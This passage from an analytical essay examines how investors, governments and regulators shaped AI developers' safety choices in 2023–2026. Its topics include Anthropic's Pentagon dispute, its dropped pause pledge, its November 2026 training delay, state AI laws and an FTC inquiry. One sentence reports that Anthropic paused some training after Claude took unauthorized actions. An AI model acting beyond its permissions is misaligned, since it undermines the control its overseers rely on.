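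Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Their sourcing is broad, but Sutskever and Amodei both later left OpenAI and founded competitors. Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through a review is compatible with the story, because the review could have taken place between the Indian test and the public release in March 2023.

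If the report is accurate, this is the clearest case of an investor being less cautious than the developer it financed. Microsoft's licence let it act alone, so it did not need to win over OpenAI's managers, as large shareholders must in the economists' models. The episode did not visibly damage the partnership, since OpenAI accepted another $10 billion from Microsoft in January 2023. A developer that relies on one company for both money and computing is in a weak position to enforce a safety agreement against that company.

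OpenAI gave its board the right to reverse its leaders' decisions when it first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to ETV Bharat. That right covered only OpenAI's own decisions. To restrain a partner that already has the model, OpenAI would need a contract that penalised a breach, for instance by suspending the partner's licence.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

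Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy strictly prohibited fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit every lawful use. Anthropic said neither restriction affected current operations, so the dispute was about possible future military uses.

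Anthropic would not give up the limits, and in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Defense Department also moved to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said government contractors would then have to stop using Anthropic's technology in every part of their business. Anthropic replied that he had no power to require this outside defence contracts.

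Anthropic's managers decided the limits, subject to the board. Investors had elected only one director, but many talked to the managers. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) cites seven people who said investors had repeated their support for Anthropic while urging it to find a solution. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached their own contacts in the administration.

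All seven sources are anonymous, but there are enough of them that the pressure is well established. It is less clear how far the investors wanted Anthropic to go. Their talks focused on avoiding a ban among Pentagon contractors, which Anthropic might have achieved through better diplomacy without changing its limits. Some investors also thought Amodei could not be seen to give in, because that would alienate employees and the customers his stand had attracted.

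Amazon's position was the most ambiguous. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the dispute with Amodei, and Anthropic also came up when Jassy met Hegseth, according to two people briefed on the meeting (Albergotti, 2026, *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*). Fortune (2026), citing the outlet that published Albergotti's article, reported that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. An industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon on 4 March to express concern but did not name Anthropic. Amazon owned a large stake in Anthropic, which was also the biggest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, but it sold cloud services to the government as well.

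Fortune expected the largest investors to have more influence than the roughly 270 other Anthropic shareholders. If they did press Anthropic to drop the limits, they failed, because Anthropic kept both and went to court. By June the Department of War had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic was sending senior technical staff to Washington to argue against a new export control.

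In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government's actions were retaliatory and violated the company's First Amendment rights. But in September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

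Refusing the Pentagon put only a small share of Anthropic's sales directly at risk. Even if the military had spent the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $19 billion in early March. Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store during the dispute. But business customers supplied about 80% of revenue, and nobody could be sure how many of them a broad ban would drive away. Amodei therefore took a real risk against the wishes of at least some investors, though he may have judged that giving in would hurt him more with employees and customers.

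An investor with a majority of Anthropic's votes and large government contracts of its own could have replaced the directors and accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic had no such investor, so its managers had to worry about the government, their staff and their customers, who all had more immediate power over the company than its shareholders did.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In the same month as its clash with the Pentagon, Anthropic loosened its own safety policy. The old version committed it to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". At least one board member supported the change and defended it in writing.

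Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and cybersecurity tests after incidents earlier in the year, and that OpenAI had also paused some model work over safety concerns. Companies can justify a pause to shareholders more easily after an incident than before one, because another incident could cost more than the delay.

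### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced another pause, which he said did not follow an incident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, is the longest and most expensive stage of building it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

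Amodei wanted the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to this kind of work from the teams that build its models, on top of the dozens it had moved in recent months. The delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

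This decision, too, was up to Anthropic's managers and board. There is no good public evidence of what Amazon or Google wanted. As suppliers of computing, they were less threatened by the delay than it might seem, because Anthropic still owes its minimum payments and can use spare capacity to serve customers.

Investors had reason to expect something more modest from the prospectus Anthropic filed five weeks earlier. Mowshowitz read it as committing Anthropic to admit outside evaluators but leaving any wider slowdown to the industry as a whole. He also thought it played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he noted its claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it could not use its models to build better ones.

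The November announcement departs from that position less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic acted alone, but it continued smaller-scale research, and its 14-day waiting period is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Amodei also wrote that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". The company left the more expensive steps for a time when its competitors would have to take them too.

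### How much the delay achieved

Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic keeps doing research during the delay, so it can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

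Anthropic has adopted its 14-day waiting period only as an experiment, and the period would matter more if the company kept to it. Lifland's group predicts that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the time when AI speeds up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these figures are medians of very wide distributions.

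The length of the delay only partly measures what Anthropic was trying to do. Six weeks of security work could make the weights harder to steal, even if the next model becomes dangerous almost as soon as it would have otherwise. Moving more than 100 people may also prove a larger sacrifice than the delay, because their old teams will still be without them long after training has started.

Investors did not object. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened (at the offer price, 7% of the outstanding shares is worth about $77 billion), so they seemed to treat the news as good for profits, or at least as harmless. But rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which some investors may have taken as a sign of how capable its unreleased models were.

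Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, had already given reasons in September why investors might not mind slower development. Anthropic could still earn a great deal from models it was already selling, its main rival had made similar promises, and, on a cynical view, "pacing" would reduce its spending on computing. The last reason looks weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed its minimum payments. A price rise on one morning does not show which of these explanations is right, or what shareholders would think of a delay that lost customers to OpenAI.

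The timing also drew suspicion. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to postpone Anthropic's share offering. The delay came only after the company had collected the money. Anthropic might answer that a well-funded company can wait more easily, but for that reason the delay does not show what its managers would do when short of cash.

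Safety critics also put pressure on Anthropic. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics had no formal power over the company, but they could make it harder to recruit staff, and Amodei writes in his essay that safety practices attract candidates.

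### Free to be careful, free not to be

These events support two opposing views of dispersed ownership. The hopeful view is that investors without votes cannot punish managers for an expensive precaution, so managers are free to take it. The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence for this view, because Anthropic accepted a serious risk to its sales even though some investors objected. The November delay is weaker evidence, because it cost little and shareholders seem to have liked it.

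On a pessimistic reading, no investor could have made Anthropic's managers be careful either. When the managers dropped their binding pledge to pause in February, an investor who thought this reckless had no more power to stop them than one who disliked the fight with the Pentagon. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was best placed to object, but its directors did not yet hold a majority of the board. The same managers chose a voluntary delay in November, and they can end it whenever they like.

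Amodei says Anthropic's record is a reason to trust it, because at many points it has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term sacrifice, sometimes does not, and at other times is left with little choice by circumstances.

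The pessimistic reading explains more of what happened. Anthropic's managers resisted investors when they had employees and customers on their side, and they compromised on safety when they feared falling behind competitors. Competition also seems to matter more than the form of ownership. OpenAI, where a foundation appoints the board and a safety committee can halt releases, paused some work after safety problems, just as Anthropic did. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) himself warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". A rule that binds every large developer at least keeps careful ones from falling behind the rest by following it.

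### Duties that apply whoever owns the company

Amodei compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf, in a further objection to voluntary promises, argues that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. American states have begun to write such promises into law, and the White House has obtained voluntary commitments.

| Measure | Starts | What large developers must do |
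|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |
| White House commitments | Signed September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

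The New York law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so it covers OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither law exempts a company because it has a public mission or a board that investors cannot remove.

The fines are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic earned about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The duty to report is probably more valuable, because officials would otherwise learn of many incidents only if the company chose to publish them. Whistleblower protection matters for a similar reason. Employees know more about a rushed safety test than any shareholder does, but many have a reason to keep quiet because they hold shares or options.

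A published framework can also be weak. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Such a rule would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, and would only have required the kind of explanation that Anthropic gave anyway.

Illinois goes further. Its law is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it is harder to judge whether those tests were good enough. An auditor that wants to be rehired the next year also has a reason not to press the company on this.

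Auditors will come in sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and sets no fixed penalty for companies that break their commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before those standards exist. The accord also covers two of Anthropic's largest corporate shareholders, Google and Nvidia, though as companies with AI businesses of their own.

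Listing on Nasdaq added disclosure duties, but these protect investors. Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus says little about the risks to everyone else. It focuses on investors because securities law requires a company to describe a disaster as a threat to the value of its shares. Once the company has done so, shareholders will find it harder to complain that it misled them.

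### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC, which had studied the cloud partnerships in 2024, turned to safety in October 2026, when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of about 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the FTC also demanded that Anthropic executives testify. The FTC sent demands to individuals at other AI companies too, but did not name them.

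The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct that harms consumers, so safety promises carry some legal weight even where no statute requires them. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model in a certain way and then skips the tests, the FTC could argue that the developer deceived them. Sworn testimony would help establish who knew about the skipped tests, which outside shareholders and the public have almost no way to find out. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

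Anthropic also predicted in the prospectus that it would continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. It has some reason to worry, since a court found in August that the administration had retaliated against it over the Pentagon dispute. The FTC sent OpenAI the same kind of document demand, so it has not singled out Anthropic entirely. But when officials are in a dispute with a company, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether an inquiry is about safety or the dispute.

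That problem would grow if officials could block a model. The state laws mostly require developers to describe, report and check what they do, and leave release decisions to them. Amodei's essay proposes letting the government block both commercial releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of measuring these risks is so young. He still supports the power because he thinks it would be better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.
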